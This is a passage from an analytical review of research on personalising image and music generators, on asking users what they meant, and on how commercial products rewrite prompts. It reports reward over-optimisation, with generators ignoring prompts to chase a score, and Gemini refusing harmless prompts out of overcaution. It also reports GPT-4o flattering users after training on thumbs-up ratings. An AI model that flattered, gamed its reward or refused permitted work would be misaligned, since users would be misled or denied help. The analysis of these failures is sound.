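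The results are on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players. A lead of *g* points corresponds to a win rate of 1/(1 + 10<sup>−*g*/400</sup>).

| Images | Score | Expected win rate against the originals |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned to the viewer with PAMELA | 1065 | 57% |
| Tuned to someone else with PAMELA | 1038 | 53% |
| Originals | 1016 | 50% |
| Tuned with HPSv3 | 959 | 42% |
| Tuned with Q-Align | 922 | 37% |

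Images tuned to the viewer scored 27 points higher than images tuned to someone else, which corresponds to a win rate of about 54%. Images tuned to the viewer beat HPSv3's images by 106 points, but images tuned to someone else beat them by 79, so most of the improvement over a general scorer was not personal. The gain over the original images was only 49 points, of which 27 were personal. Both kinds of PAMELA image beat the originals by more than the margin of error, but Maerten and colleagues do not claim that the 27-point difference between the two kinds exceeds it. With only six target users, one or two people with distinctive tastes could have had a large effect on that difference.

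ViPer produced a much larger personal effect. Salehi and colleagues had 20 people comment on 8 to 20 images each, then rank sets of eight new images, each set made from a single prompt. When one image was made for the participant and the other seven had no personalisation, participants ranked their own first 86.1% of the time. When the other seven were made for other participants, they did so 65.4% of the time. Guessing would give 12.5%. If those seven were equally attractive, the 65.4% rate would correspond to participants preferring their own image to any one of the others about 93% of the time.

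Differences between the two studies could explain much of the gap between 54% and 93%. ViPer's users described what they liked in words, and their profiles could specify styles as different as gloomy surrealism and quiet minimalism. Salehi and colleagues also tried to limit the overlap between participants' tastes. PAMELA learned only from ratings, and often changed subtler things such as lighting or camera angle. Personalisation probably works best for people who have strong tastes and can describe them, so ViPer's result may not hold for users who struggle to describe theirs.

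### Real users and invented ones

ViPer's participants were real, but the model that turned their comments into profiles was trained on 5,000 invented people. Salehi and colleagues gave each invented person about 50 liked and disliked attributes and had GPT-4 write matching comments. For PrefGen, Mo and colleagues had another language model play 50,153 personas, built a dataset of about a million generated images around them, and used 80% of the personas for training. PrefGen infers a user's taste from earlier likes and dislikes and passes it to the image generator as an extra input.

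In 2025, Dang and colleagues introduced a related method called personalised preference fine-tuning. It has a model summarise four of a user's earlier choices and trains the generator to use the summary. *Personalize at Test Time* compares its own approach with a reproduction of this method, using real people's choices.

| Method | Whose preferences | Who judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal weights, predicting choices | 631 real Pick-a-Pic users | The same users, through their other choices | 77% correct, against 69.5% with shared weights |
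| Personal weights, generating images | The same real users | GPT-5.5 | Beat ordinary images 63.0% of the time |
| Personalised preference fine-tuning (reproduction) | The same real users | GPT-5.5 | Beat ordinary images 58.5% of the time |
| PrefGen | Invented personas in training | 15 people with design experience | Beat each rival method more than 63% of the time |
| ViPer | Invented people in training, 20 real people in the test | The 20 real people | Own image first out of eight 65.4% of the time |

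These percentages measure different things, so they don't rank the methods. GPT-5.5 wrote a profile from ten of a user's choices, then judged which image fitted it better. PrefGen's experts judged which image suited somebody else's history. Neither test shows that the user would have liked the result. Mo and colleagues also tested PrefGen on the histories of 38 real Pick-a-Pic users, where it scored 76.8 and its rivals scored 69.4 or less. An automatic scorer that the same team had trained gave those scores.

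The 77% is the strongest evidence that real people have preferences a system can learn. When the researchers grouped users by how many choices the system had to learn from, the benefit of personal weights was between 5.5 and 7.9 percentage points in every group, including users with only 11 to 20 choices. But the users studied were the dataset's most active, and their tastes may be more settled than those of casual users.

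Part of the 77% could also reflect what a user wanted from a particular prompt rather than a lasting taste. Pick-a-Pic replaced only the rejected image after each choice, so consecutive comparisons often shared a prompt and an image. The researchers held back 50 comparisons per user for testing but don't mention keeping their prompts out of the training data, so some test comparisons may have come from the same prompts as training comparisons.

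PAL's results on the same dataset also call for caution, because a version with a single typical user, and therefore no personalisation, already beat earlier models. Chen and colleagues suspect that Pick-a-Pic contains too little variety in people's preferences, partly because a few users supplied much of the data. They therefore created disagreement by tinting some images and having one group prefer red tones and the other blue. PAL then predicted 95.2% of choices, compared with 75.4% for a model with one score for everyone.

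In a similar test on text summaries, a majority preferred longer summaries and a minority preferred shorter ones. PAL reached 91.6% accuracy for new users after ten choices from each. These results show that PAL can place someone in a group from a few choices when the groups differ by a simple rule, but not that real people fall into such groups, or that ten choices would be enough if they didn't.

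### Over-optimising for one person

Training can over-optimise a score for one person just as it can a pooled score. Salehi and colleagues trained a separate copy of the image generator Stable Diffusion for each of several invented users, rewarding images by how closely they matched that user's written profile. With more training, the images became less varied, repeating the same faces and textures. In the worst cases, the generator ignored the prompt and kept producing the same high-scoring images.

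Training on a scorer that had learned to predict which images a user would like also reduced image quality. Over-optimisation may be harder to catch in a personalised model than in a shared one, because developers can listen to samples from one music generator, as the MusicRL team did, but can't inspect a separate generator for every customer.

It's safer to leave the generator unchanged. *Personalize at Test Time* adjusts only the random noise from which an image starts, in 30 small steps, and its images scored about the same as ordinary ones on four general measures of quality and text match. But a system can also over-optimise by rewriting the prompt. In an example from Maerten and colleagues, the original prompt asked for raw concrete walls with fiddle-leaf figs and trailing plants. The rewritten prompt placed the wall in a "mystical forest" for one user and moved the scene to a city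 street for another. For a third, it kept the wall and added warm afternoon light.

The researchers ran the process twice for each user and got the forest and the street both times. They reasonably take this as a sign that PAMELA has found stable preferences. Although they had instructed the language model to keep the prompt's content, someone who wanted a living-room wall would have received a forest. PAMELA takes the prompt into account, but it learned from ratings of how attractive an image was, not of whether it showed the setting the person had meant. A more accurate model of a user's taste could therefore consistently lead the system to a reading she didn't intend.

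### Whether taste reveals what a prompt means

A profile of someone's taste may not show what they mean by a prompt. ViPer's instructions for extracting preferences tell the model to focus on artistic features and ignore subject matter. A profile might therefore record that a user likes pastel colours and soft lighting, but not that she is planning a registry-office wedding. If she asked for a picture of a wedding, ViPer could use the colours she likes but show a church. Explicit words in the prompt can override the profile. In one example, a user who disliked Cubism asked for a Cubist cityscape and got one. But an underspecified prompt lacks the words that would make its meaning clear.

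A user's history is more useful when the interpretation of a prompt depends on something lasting about the user. Salehi and colleagues point out that image generators often respond to "love" with a heterosexual couple and to "religion" with Christian symbols, and they show examples in which a user's profile changed such defaults. Someone who wants two women in a picture of a couple today will probably want the same next month, so a system that stores this preference can keep her from having to repeat it.

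Other readings depend on the occasion. Suppose the listener with five choices picked electronic clips during the week and guitar on a Saturday. The fitted weight of 0.54 implies that she mildly prefers electronic music, but she may want it strongly on weekdays and not at all at weekends. A personalised reward model separates her choices from other people's but still pools them across days, so the day of the week becomes a hidden context.

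This limits how much a longer history can help. If she wants techno-pop on five days out of seven and guitar on the other two, a system that has learned these proportions exactly but doesn't have the day can be right at most 71% of the time. To do better, it would need the day or some other clue about the occasion, or it would have to ask her. Training on invented users can't teach a system to look for such clues if each invented user has a fixed list of likes and dislikes, as in ViPer and PrefGen.

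Existing data could show how much of what these systems learn carries over to new requests. Researchers could fit personal weights on some of a Pick-a-Pic user's prompts and test them only on others. If accuracy stayed near 77%, the weights would reflect a lasting taste. If it fell towards the 69.5% achieved with shared weights, the personal weights would mostly have captured what the user wanted from particular prompts.

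## Experiments that ask the user what was meant

A listener who wants techno-pop on weekdays and guitar on Saturdays could tell the system which she wants today, if it asked. Researchers have tried single questions, longer conversations, editable displays of the system's assumptions, and repeated choices among pictures. To test these methods, they need a record of what the user meant that doesn't come from the system. Each study gets that record differently, which affects how far its results apply to ordinary users.

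### Early tests

Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Elephant Flying?*, collected 1,200 ambiguous prompts and listed 4,690 possible meanings for them. In "an elephant and a bird flying", for example, the elephant may or may not be in the air. Given six worked examples, a small language model generated either a question about a prompt or descriptions of several possible scenes. For each listed meaning, a person acted as a user who intended it and answered the question or picked the matching scene, or gave no answer if the output didn't help. The system added the answer to the prompt and passed the combined text to an image generator.

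Mechanical Turk workers judged 400 of the resulting images. Overall, the answers made images match the intended meaning more often. But they seemed to have the opposite effect for prompts with an ambiguous preposition, such as "The girl approaches the shelf with a green plate". For prompts like "The wolf eats the rabbit. Also the cat", the generators' success rate was below that of random guessing. These failures may be due more to the limits of 2022 generators than to any problem with asking the user, since an answer does little to help a generator that can't draw the scene.

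Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, compared conversation with written instructions. The three text tasks were to predict which articles a person would want to read, when they thought it ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses they considered valid. Some of the 388 participants wrote a short paragraph about their preferences. Others spent five minutes answering GPT-4's open questions, answering its yes-or-no questions, or judging examples it had made up. The researchers call these three methods generative active task elicitation, or GATE. GPT-4 then predicted each person's judgments on new cases.

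GATE's predictions beat those from written instructions in 6 of 10 comparisons at the end of the session, and in 7 of 10 when the speed of learning also counted. Yes-or-no questions did better in all three tasks, although the difference in the bread task was not statistically reliable. Participants found the conversations no more mentally demanding than writing, and often less so. In the email task, written instructions made the predictions slightly worse than no information. This may be chance, but some participants also misdescribed their preferences. One wrote that an address should end with ".com or co.uk" and later accepted one ending in ".edu".

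*Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty* (Hahn, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) brought conversation to image generation and let users see what the system assumes. Its agents turn a prompt into a "belief graph", which lists the things that may appear in the image, their attributes and their relationships. Each entry has a probability and an importance score. For a homemade breakfast on a wooden table, the graph might give a 9% chance that the food is American and a 35% chance that there is a fork. The user can edit these entries directly or answer the agent's questions.

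The researchers built three agents. The first multiplies each entry's importance by its uncertainty and asks a multiple-choice question about the entry with the highest product. The second uses a language model to write a question based on the graph. The third doesn't use the graph and bases its questions on the conversation and a few principles, such as not asking for the same information twice. Each agent talked for 15 turns to a simulated user who had a detailed description of a target image. The third agent did best on most measures. In the table, the match score estimates how well the final image fits the target's description, from 0 to 1. Human raters also compared one image from each agent with one made from the original prompt, ranking all four by how closely their content matched the target.

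| Test images | Match score, no questions | Match score, third agent | Ranked closest in content, no questions | Ranked closest in content, third agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 0.30 | 0.78 | 18.4% | 29.7% |
| ImageInWords | 0.37 | 0.66 | 21.5% | 24.4% |
| DesignBench | 0.35 | 0.96 | 12.7% | 36.5% |

The human rankings show a much smaller improvement than the automatic scores. Hahn and colleagues report that raters chose an agent's image as the best in more than 80% of cases, but three of the four images came from agents, so choosing at random would produce 75%. On ImageInWords, the third agent's image barely beat the one made without questions. Its lead was clearer for style, where raters ranked it first in 37% to 64% of cases, compared with 3% to 16% for the image made without questions.

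### Learning which questions to ask

The agents in these studies followed instructions about what to ask. M R and colleagues instead trained an assistant by rewarding it for what its questions uncovered. They began with long descriptions of photographs written by people. A language model split each description into separate details, gave each one an importance weight between 0 and 1, and wrote a yes-or-no check for it. The researchers then hid between 1 and 15 of these details, choosing important ones more often, and had a model rewrite the rest as an ordinary request.

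The assistant, based on the small language model Qwen3-8B, sees only the request. It puts questions to a simulated user, a second language model that has the full description. The simulated user's instructions are to answer only what the assistant asks, to give one detail at a time, to turn away open-ended questions, and to say it has no preference where the description is silent. The assistant then writes a final description, and a third model checks which hidden details it contains. The reward is

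$$u = \frac{\text{total weight of the hidden details recovered}}{\text{total weight of all hidden details}}$$

One test request is for a view of a yellow, diamond-shaped caution sign on a dark pole in daytime, with two birds nearby. The researchers hid eight details of this photograph, but three are enough to show how the reward works. Suppose the assistant can ask three questions. It asks what is on the sign and learns that it shows a horse and buggy. It then asks about the season, but the user has no preference. Finally, it asks what else should be in the picture, and the user refuses to answer. When the assistant writes the description, it guesses a blue sky because the request mentioned daytime.

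| Hidden detail | Importance | Recovered? |
|---|---|---|
| The sign shows a black horse and buggy | 0.9 | Yes, by asking |
| The background is a blue sky | 0.7 | Yes, by guessing |
| There is a tree in the scene | 0.5 | No |

The weighted reward is (0.9 + 0.7)/(0.9 + 0.7 + 0.5), or 0.76. In training, M R and colleagues gave every detail the same weight, which makes the reward 2/3, or 0.67. The two versions ranked all their tests in the same order, so the choice made little difference.

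The assistant makes 32 attempts at each request, and training compares each attempt with the group's average. If the average here were 0.40, this attempt would score 0.27 above it, and training would make its questions more likely. An attempt that recovered only the sky would score 0.07 below average. An attempt therefore gets no extra credit for a lucky guess that most of the others also made.

In tests with the simulated user, the untrained assistant recovered 27.7% of hidden details when it could ask one question per detail, and the trained assistant recovered 78.2%. Without questions, the untrained assistant recovered 14.8% and the trained one 13.6%, so training improved the assistant's questions rather than its guesses. When the assistant could choose when to stop asking, it usually asked too few questions and recovered fewer details.

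### The study with 76 people

M R and colleagues then ran a preregistered study in which 76 people completed six rounds each, for a total of 456. In each round, a participant looked at a photograph, wrote a prompt for it, and answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they chose. The system generated an image only after the questions ended. Three rounds used the trained assistant and three used the untrained one. The researchers told participants they would receive a bonus for matching the photograph closely. They slightly relaxed their preregistered exclusion rule, which affected three people.

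The first two rows of the table show how much closer the result came to the photograph or its description after the conversation, compared with the participant's own prompt. Closeness is measured by cosine similarity, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. The adjusted differences control for which photograph participants saw and, except in the row for questions answered, how many questions they answered.

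| Average per round | Untrained | Trained | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in similarity, final image | 0.0085 | 0.0160 | 0.014 (0.005 to 0.024) |
| Gain in similarity, final description | 0.018 | 0.035 | 0.034 (0.016 to 0.052) |
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 | −2.27 (−2.82 to −1.72) |
| Duration | 534 seconds | 440 seconds | 2 seconds (about −59 to 63) |
| Text generated by the assistant | 5,563 tokens | 2,698 tokens | −1,420 (−1,695 to −1,146) |

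The trained assistant roughly doubled the benefit of the conversation compared with the untrained one, while asking for fewer answers. The two did not differ reliably when people answered no questions or only one, which suggests that the conversation caused the improvement. The trained assistant also generated about half as much text, including hidden reasoning, so it needed less computation. Its rounds were 94 seconds shorter on average because people answered fewer questions, and the difference disappears after adjusting for the number of questions. Each exchange was longer, with about 21 more words in the assistant's questions and about 17 more in people's answers.

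The gain in image similarity is small. Before any adjustment, which assistant a participant used accounts for less than 1% of the variation in that gain. Participants didn't compare the images or say which they preferred, so it's unclear whether they would have noticed a difference. With both assistants, the final descriptions were slightly less similar to the photograph itself than participants' own prompts were, though the drop was smaller with the trained assistant.

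The comparison is also narrow. The study tested neither a rival method nor a better untrained model. Participants' first prompts had a median length of 74 words, so the assistant was filling gaps in detailed requests. Good questions might help much more with a prompt as short as "a wedding", but this study doesn't show that.

### Requests for music

A listener may find it even harder to describe what she wants to hear. She may want something like a particular band, or something suitable for a rainy drive, without knowing the names of the instruments or rhythms involved. *MIRA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for such requests. The system looks up the references in a request, works out what they imply about the music, and writes a checklist of features it can listen for. Unlike the other systems here, it doesn't ask the user anything.

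MIRA then generates a clip, and a model called MusicFlamingo estimates the probability that the clip has each feature on the list. A language model rewrites the prompt to add the missing features while trying to keep those the clip already has. MIRA repeats this with several versions of the prompt, generating up to nine clips in total, and returns the clip with the highest average probability across the features.

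The researchers tested MIRA on 100 requests based on user requests to the music platform Mureka. For each one, a language model drafted a separate checklist, hidden from MIRA, and one of three music experts revised it. With nine clips, the share of this checklist that MusicFlamingo rated as met rose from 67.6% to 76.3% for the music generator ACE-Step. For a second generator, YuE2-3B, it rose from 76.5% to 82.1%, about the same as the 81.9% that the commercial system Suno v5.5 achieved with direct prompting.

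Part of the improvement comes just from having nine attempts. The researchers checked this on 20 of the requests by using ACE-Step to generate nine clips from one prompt and keeping the best.

| ACE-Step, 20 requests | Stated requirements | Implied requirements | All requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clip | 80.3% | 71.0% | 75.9% |
| Best of nine clips | 87.4% | 71.9% | 80.0% |
| MIRA with nine clips | 88.0% | 78.2% | 83.6% |

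Repeated attempts were almost enough to meet the user's stated requirements but did little to meet the implied ones. Looking up references and rewriting the prompt helped with those. MusicFlamingo both guided the search and graded the result, so over-optimisation could inflate these figures. But in blind ratings, experts also rated ACE-Step's clips higher on average with MIRA than without it.

However, the experts decided what each request implied without asking the people who had made it. This is reasonable when a reference narrows the choice. But for "upbeat workout music", an expert would have to choose between guitar and techno-pop or leave the style off the list. If MIRA's own checklist specified techno-pop, each further attempt would score higher while moving further from what a listener who meant guitar wanted.

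### Choosing among pictures over several turns

People who can't describe what they want may still recognise it. Nabati, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Adaptive and Sequential Text-to-Image Generation*, built a system called PASTA on this idea. The user types a prompt, and the system expands it in four different ways without showing the user the expansions. The user then sees 16 images in four columns, one column for each expansion, and picks the best column. The system expands the prompt again in light of that choice, and this continues for five turns.

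At each turn, PASTA uses a language model to propose many expansions of the user's prompt. A second model, trained by reinforcement learning, estimates how much each expansion would add to the user's satisfaction over the remaining turns, and PASTA shows the four with the highest estimates. The training data came from more than 7,000 five-turn sessions completed by about 100 paid raters and more than 30,000 sessions with simulated users. Nabati and colleagues report that human raters were significantly more satisfied with PASTA than with an untrained language model doing the same job.

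PASTA scores a set of four expansions by averaging their values. This makes selection fast, but an average can't show that two columns duplicate each other, as with the church wedding and its near-copy. PASTA relies on its large pool of candidates and on looking several turns ahead to keep the columns varied.

### Answering compared with choosing

Choosing one of four columns conveys at most as much information as two yes-or-no answers, so five turns convey at most as much as ten. The choice also doesn't show which feature of the column mattered. Someone who picks a column of church weddings may like the building, the light or the flowers. And users can choose only from what the system shows. M R and colleagues quote APPO's developers, whose system also learns from chosen images, as saying that recovering a missing main object remains difficult. A user who wanted a registry office but saw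 only churches could fix that by typing "registry office" if the system let her. PASTA's raters could add a comment of up to 12 words, but most didn't.

Choosing works better when people's descriptions of their preferences are incomplete or wrong. In the GATE email task, having people judge made-up examples was the only method that predicted their verdicts significantly better than no interaction. One participant saw an address ending in ".edu", a case that the written rule had missed. But for recommending articles, Li and colleagues found that open questions worked significantly better than having people label existing articles. People can probably say what they like to read about more easily than they can list every acceptable form of email address.

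Images and music involve both kinds of preference. A user can easily say that the wedding is at a registry office, so one question settles it. She may find it much harder to describe the mood or light she wants, though she could judge them at a glance. It would make sense to ask about the contents first and then show examples that differ in style. But none of these experiments had the same people use both methods for their own image prompts, so the best order and the benefit of each step are still guesses.

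### Fixed and changing intentions

The studies got their record of what the user meant from different places.

| Study | Source of the intention | What the user did |
|---|---|---|
| Mehrabi and colleagues | A list of meanings for each prompt | Answered a question or picked a described scene |
| GATE | The participants' own preferences | Answered questions or judged examples |
| Hahn and colleagues | A target image | Answered questions (simulated user) |
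| M R and colleagues | A photograph and its description | Answered questions |
| MIRA | An expert's reading of a request | Nothing after the request |
| PASTA | The raters' own ideas | Chose among images |

A photograph makes measurement possible because it settles almost every visible detail, so a participant who is asked whether there is a tree can look. But a person planning a wedding invitation may have no view on trees, and the question may prompt her to invent one. M R and colleagues' reward counts every hidden detail as something the user wants. Their importance weights don't fix this, because they measure how much the image would change if a detail were different, not how much anyone cares about it. Hahn and colleagues also use one set of importance scores for everyone, though they acknowledge that people's judgements differ. In the furniture advertisement from the beginning, such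 scores would probably still rank the breakfast above the table.

Many users also work out what they want by looking at results, like the manager who asked a colleague to "look into" an account. Participants in the study by M R and colleagues could not do this because they had a target image to match. If a participant had liked an accidental sunset better than the photograph's blue sky, the similarity score would have counted the sunset as an error. Participants also saw no generated image until the end of a round, so they had nothing to react to while answering. M R and colleagues accept that their conclusions may not extend to preferences that are uncertain or change along the way.

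PASTA shows images at every turn, which gives users a chance to change their minds. But the researchers asked raters to start with a descriptive prompt, such as "an ancient Egyptian temple with hieroglyphs" instead of "a temple", and to judge each column against their original intent. Its user model also assumes that a user's type stays the same throughout the session. If a rater started out wanting a ruined temple and came to prefer an intact one, the model would have to treat the early choices as evidence about the later preference. The email example from GATE raises a similar problem. The participant may have forgotten about ".edu" addresses, in which case a good question would have recovered the preference, or may have had no opinion to recover until they saw one.

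### What simulated users leave out

Simulated users make training practical. M R and colleagues needed roughly 150,000 conversations, far more than they could have held with people. Their study also gives good evidence that what an assistant learns from simulated users can carry over to real ones. Training improved the final image's similarity by about 0.05 with simulated users and 0.014 with real ones. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the real users wrote their own prompts, which may have left out less.

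The simulated user always had a full written description and could answer every question without effort. M R and colleagues also created an impatient version that stopped at a random point, more often late than early. Its stopping point didn't depend on how good the questions were, whereas real people stopped sooner with the trained assistant than with the other one. The researchers suggest that people stop once they feel they have said enough. The study can't rule out that longer questions tired them instead, because it didn't measure mental effort. Training with the impatient version brought no clear benefit.

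An assistant may also learn to ask questions that suit the simulated user. M R and colleagues checked 667 of the simulated user's answers to the trained assistant and found that 31% revealed two or more hidden details, although the simulated user was instructed to reveal only one. In 81% of cases where an answer revealed a hidden detail, the assistant had named only the topic. It asked real participants questions such as "What specific elements should be included in the scene composition?" A language model can easily answer that from a written description, but a person with only a vague idea of the scene may find it as hard as writing the prompt.

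Simulated users can misrepresent people's preferences too. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 play people with invented backgrounds. The model imitated human answers well for articles and email addresses but not for the moral question about stealing bread. PASTA's simulated users always choose according to their preferences, while real people may favour a column because of its position or what they saw before. Nabati and colleagues mention both effects but leave them out to keep the model simple.

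### Questions that suggest an answer

A question can also change what the user asks for. "Guitar or techno-pop?" leaves out the mixed clip that most listeners would have enjoyed. Hahn and colleagues' first agent offers the answers it considers most likely, such as American, Indian, European or Chinese for a breakfast. Users can type something else, but picking from the list is easier. Someone who had pictured a Faroese breakfast might settle for "European", and the system would record its own guess as her choice.

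Li and colleagues checked whether GPT-4's questions had shifted people's preferences. They compared the later verdicts of people who had talked to it with those of people who had only written instructions, and saw no difference. This suggests that the questions didn't cause large shifts in one direction. But each group had only 20 to 30 people, and the comparison used the share who answered yes to each case. That share would have stayed the same if the questions had pushed equal numbers of people towards yes and towards no.

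The system also fills in whatever it didn't ask about. M R and colleagues instructed their assistant to choose the most likely option for anything important that the user had left open, and participants didn't see the description it wrote. A user who had answered three careful questions might reasonably think that the rest of the picture followed from her answers too. Hahn and colleagues' belief graph would let her check. In their survey of 143 regular users of image generators, 88% thought that seeing the list of things in the image could help or would be likely to help. The survey measured expectations, so it doesn't show whether someone looking at the graph would notice that the system had added the fork.

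## What released products show

Companies have described some of the ways their image generators and chatbots fill in what users don't specify. Their announcements, documentation and apologies concern far more people than the experiments do, but they mix facts with explanations that outsiders can rarely check. A company knows what its product produced and when it changed the product, but it often has to infer why the product behaved as it did.

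### How DALL·E 2 chose race and gender

OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 had biased defaults when depicting people, partly because of the company's own choices. OpenAI explains in *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* that filtering the training data had created or amplified biases towards certain groups, and gives "a ceo" as an example prompt. It corrected for the filter, but aimed only to make the model no more biased than one trained on unfiltered data.

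OpenAI announced another change to DALL·E 2 on 18 July 2022, according to ForkLog's *OpenAI reduces bias and enhances safety in DALL-E 2*. It applied to prompts that describe a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* reports that the change made users 12 times as likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. If that figure compares two percentages, the earlier one was at most about 8%, but OpenAI published neither. The measure also doesn't show whether users got the image they had in mind.

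The announcement didn't explain how the change worked, but users soon found clues. New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022) reports that Richard Zhang of Adobe Research asked DALL·E 2 for "a person holding a sign that says" and got a Black woman with a sign reading "BLACK". A similar prompt for pixel art produced a sign reading "FEMALE". Researchers inferred that the system was adding words to the prompt. An OpenAI spokesperson then confirmed that it added a race and gender to prompts about a generic person, "with weights based on the world's population". OpenAI wouldn't let New Scientist run its own tests.

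This is distributional pluralism with the whole world as the reference population. It involves no attempt to find out what a particular user meant, so a user in Oslo gets the same mix as a user in Lagos. As with the weddings, matching a population mainly benefits the people depicted and can give fewer users what they meant. Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford told New Scientist that the change was a "sticking plaster" because it did not change the culture behind the training data.

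### Why Google paused Gemini's images of people

Google added image generation to its Gemini app in early February 2024, using Imagen 2. Within three weeks, users were sharing pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and complaining that Gemini seemed to refuse to show white people (Gizmodo, *Google Says It Got It Wrong Over Its AI Imagery*, 2024). Google paused Gemini's images of people on 22 February and published an explanation the next day (also reported in Fox Business, *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*).

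In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Google's senior vice president Raghavan (2024) wrote that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world. Someone who asks for football players, for example, probably doesn't want them all to have the same ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range".

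The table shows how a rule that works for open prompts can fail in this way. The first prompt is OpenAI's example, the second is Raghavan's, and the third is invented.

| Prompt | Do the words state ethnicity? | Does anything else settle it? | Result if the system varies ethnicity whenever the words don't state it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Firefighter" | No | No | A range of people, as intended |
| "A white veterinarian with a dog" | Yes | – | The rule doesn't apply |
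| "Vikings landing in England" | No | Largely, through the time and place | Pictures that contradict the setting |

Under the rule, any detail the user leaves out is open. But people also leave out details they consider obvious, just as captions for portraits seldom mention the face. A user who types "Vikings" may omit ethnicity because the word already suggests it. If she wanted a Black Viking for a fantasy film, she would probably expect to have to say so.

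What users saw and when Google paused the feature are well documented, but the mechanism is not. Raghavan writes only of "tuning", which could mean adding words to prompts, as DALL·E 2 did, or further training of the model. He describes the refusals as a separate fault, saying that the model had become much more cautious over time than Google intended and treated harmless prompts as sensitive, but he doesn't explain why. In a note to staff quoted by Michigan Public (2024), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the responses "completely unacceptable" and promised better testing and a better launch process.

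### Language models that rewrite the prompt

A product can also rewrite the whole prompt. When OpenAI added DALL·E 3 to ChatGPT in 2023, users wrote their requests to the language model GPT-4, which then wrote the prompts for the image generator. OpenAI says in its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) that it tuned the system so that GPT-4 would expand vague requests with "interesting details". GPT-4's rewrite therefore settled many choices between possible meanings before the image generator started work.

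OpenAI also used prompt rewriting to change who appeared in the pictures. In an early trial, most of the people in the images were white, young and female, so the company tuned GPT-4 to describe more varied people. It tested whether the system changed the prompts it should change and what mix of people resulted. Tuning raised the combined score, which is only useful for comparing versions, from 60.8 to 64.0. Adding a second language model to revise the prompt further raised the score to as much as 77.1, but OpenAI released the version that scored 64.0, citing speed, performance and user experience.

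In the system card, OpenAI acknowledges that rewriting may change what a prompt means, introduce biases of its own, and fail to match a user's preferences. Early versions sometimes added people to a scene or gave human characteristics to things that weren't human. Even a detail that belongs in the prompt can affect other parts of the image. In one example, when a prompt for a woman playing the violin beside a male guitarist described him as Asian, she tended to look Asian too, though describing him as African had no such effect on her.

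Microsoft offered DALL·E 3 through its Azure service until March 2026, and developers could not turn off prompt rewriting. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation* gives an example in which the six-word prompt "Watercolor painting of the Seattle skyline" becomes an 86-word description with a setting sun, lush parks and a snow-covered Mount Rainier. Microsoft describes the process as maintaining the user's intent. The description does keep everything the user wrote, but its sunset would be wrong for someone who wanted Seattle in grey drizzle.

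Newer systems still rewrite prompts. According to OpenAI's *Image generation*, a chat model revises each prompt before a GPT Image model draws it. The example prompt, "gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf", doesn't make clear which animal has the scarf. Without asking the user, the chat model puts the scarf on the otter and adds that both animals are "cute and friendly" and that the style is heartwarming.

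Google's Imagen service also rewrites prompts by default. Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* gives two rewrites of one request for a raccoon in formal clothes, painted in the style of Van Gogh. The wording differs, but both put the raccoon in a suit with a white shirt and a bow tie, against a background of blue, yellow and green. So several rewrites of a prompt can share one interpretation.

The table compares the three services' developer documentation on rewriting. The OpenAI and Google entries describe the services as of June 2026.

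| Service | Can the developer turn rewriting off? | Who can read the new prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 on Microsoft Azure | No | The developer |
| OpenAI's image generation tool | The documentation gives no way to do so | The developer |
| Imagen on Google Cloud | Yes, though Google warns that quality may suffer | The developer, if the original prompt has fewer than 30 words |

A person using an application built on one of these services sees the rewritten prompt only if the application displays it. Google's limit also means that the service doesn't return the rewritten version of a long prompt, even though people who write long prompts have specified the most and might most want to check the rewrite. Google's own website does better, because when a user asks it to improve a prompt, it shows the rewritten prompt and lets the user edit it before generating anything.

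Some music generators rewrite prompts too. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Text-to-Music Generation via Structured Captions and Interpretable Evaluation* that ACE-Step 1.5 turns short requests into detailed song plans, and that Qwen-Music turns them into structured tags and lyrics. The researchers, some of them at Adobe, built a rewriter that first copies what the user stated into a form with fields such as genre, mood, tempo and instruments, then uses a language model to fill in the blanks. For "upbeat workout music", the first step could record the mood and the purpose, but the second would have to choose techno-pop, guitar or something else.

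Wu and colleagues tested this by having a model answer questions about whether each clip had the features in its prompt. Their main version averaged 0.738 out of 1 with the blanks filled in and 0.722 with them left empty. The score fell to 0.657, below the original system's 0.689, when the blanks were filled with random values from the training data. Sensible guesses therefore help a generator deliver what the user stated. The test can't show whether the guesses matched what the user left out, since the questions come from the prompt.

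### What ChatGPT learned from thumbs-up and thumbs-down

ChatGPT users can rate a response with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's models, that used these ratings as an additional reward in training. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

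OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an "early assessment" of the cause. The update combined several changes, including the new reward, better use of memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

An invented example shows how several harmless changes could have this effect. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on her business plan. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.4 and 0.9. If approval makes up a share *w* of the total reward, then

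$$\text{frank} = 0.8 - 0.3w, \qquad \text{flattering} = 0.4 + 0.5w$$

The frank answer wins until *w* passes one half. A change that raises *w* from zero to 0.2 doesn't affect which answer wins, so it would probably pass a test. Three changes of that size raise *w* to 0.6, and the flattering answer wins.

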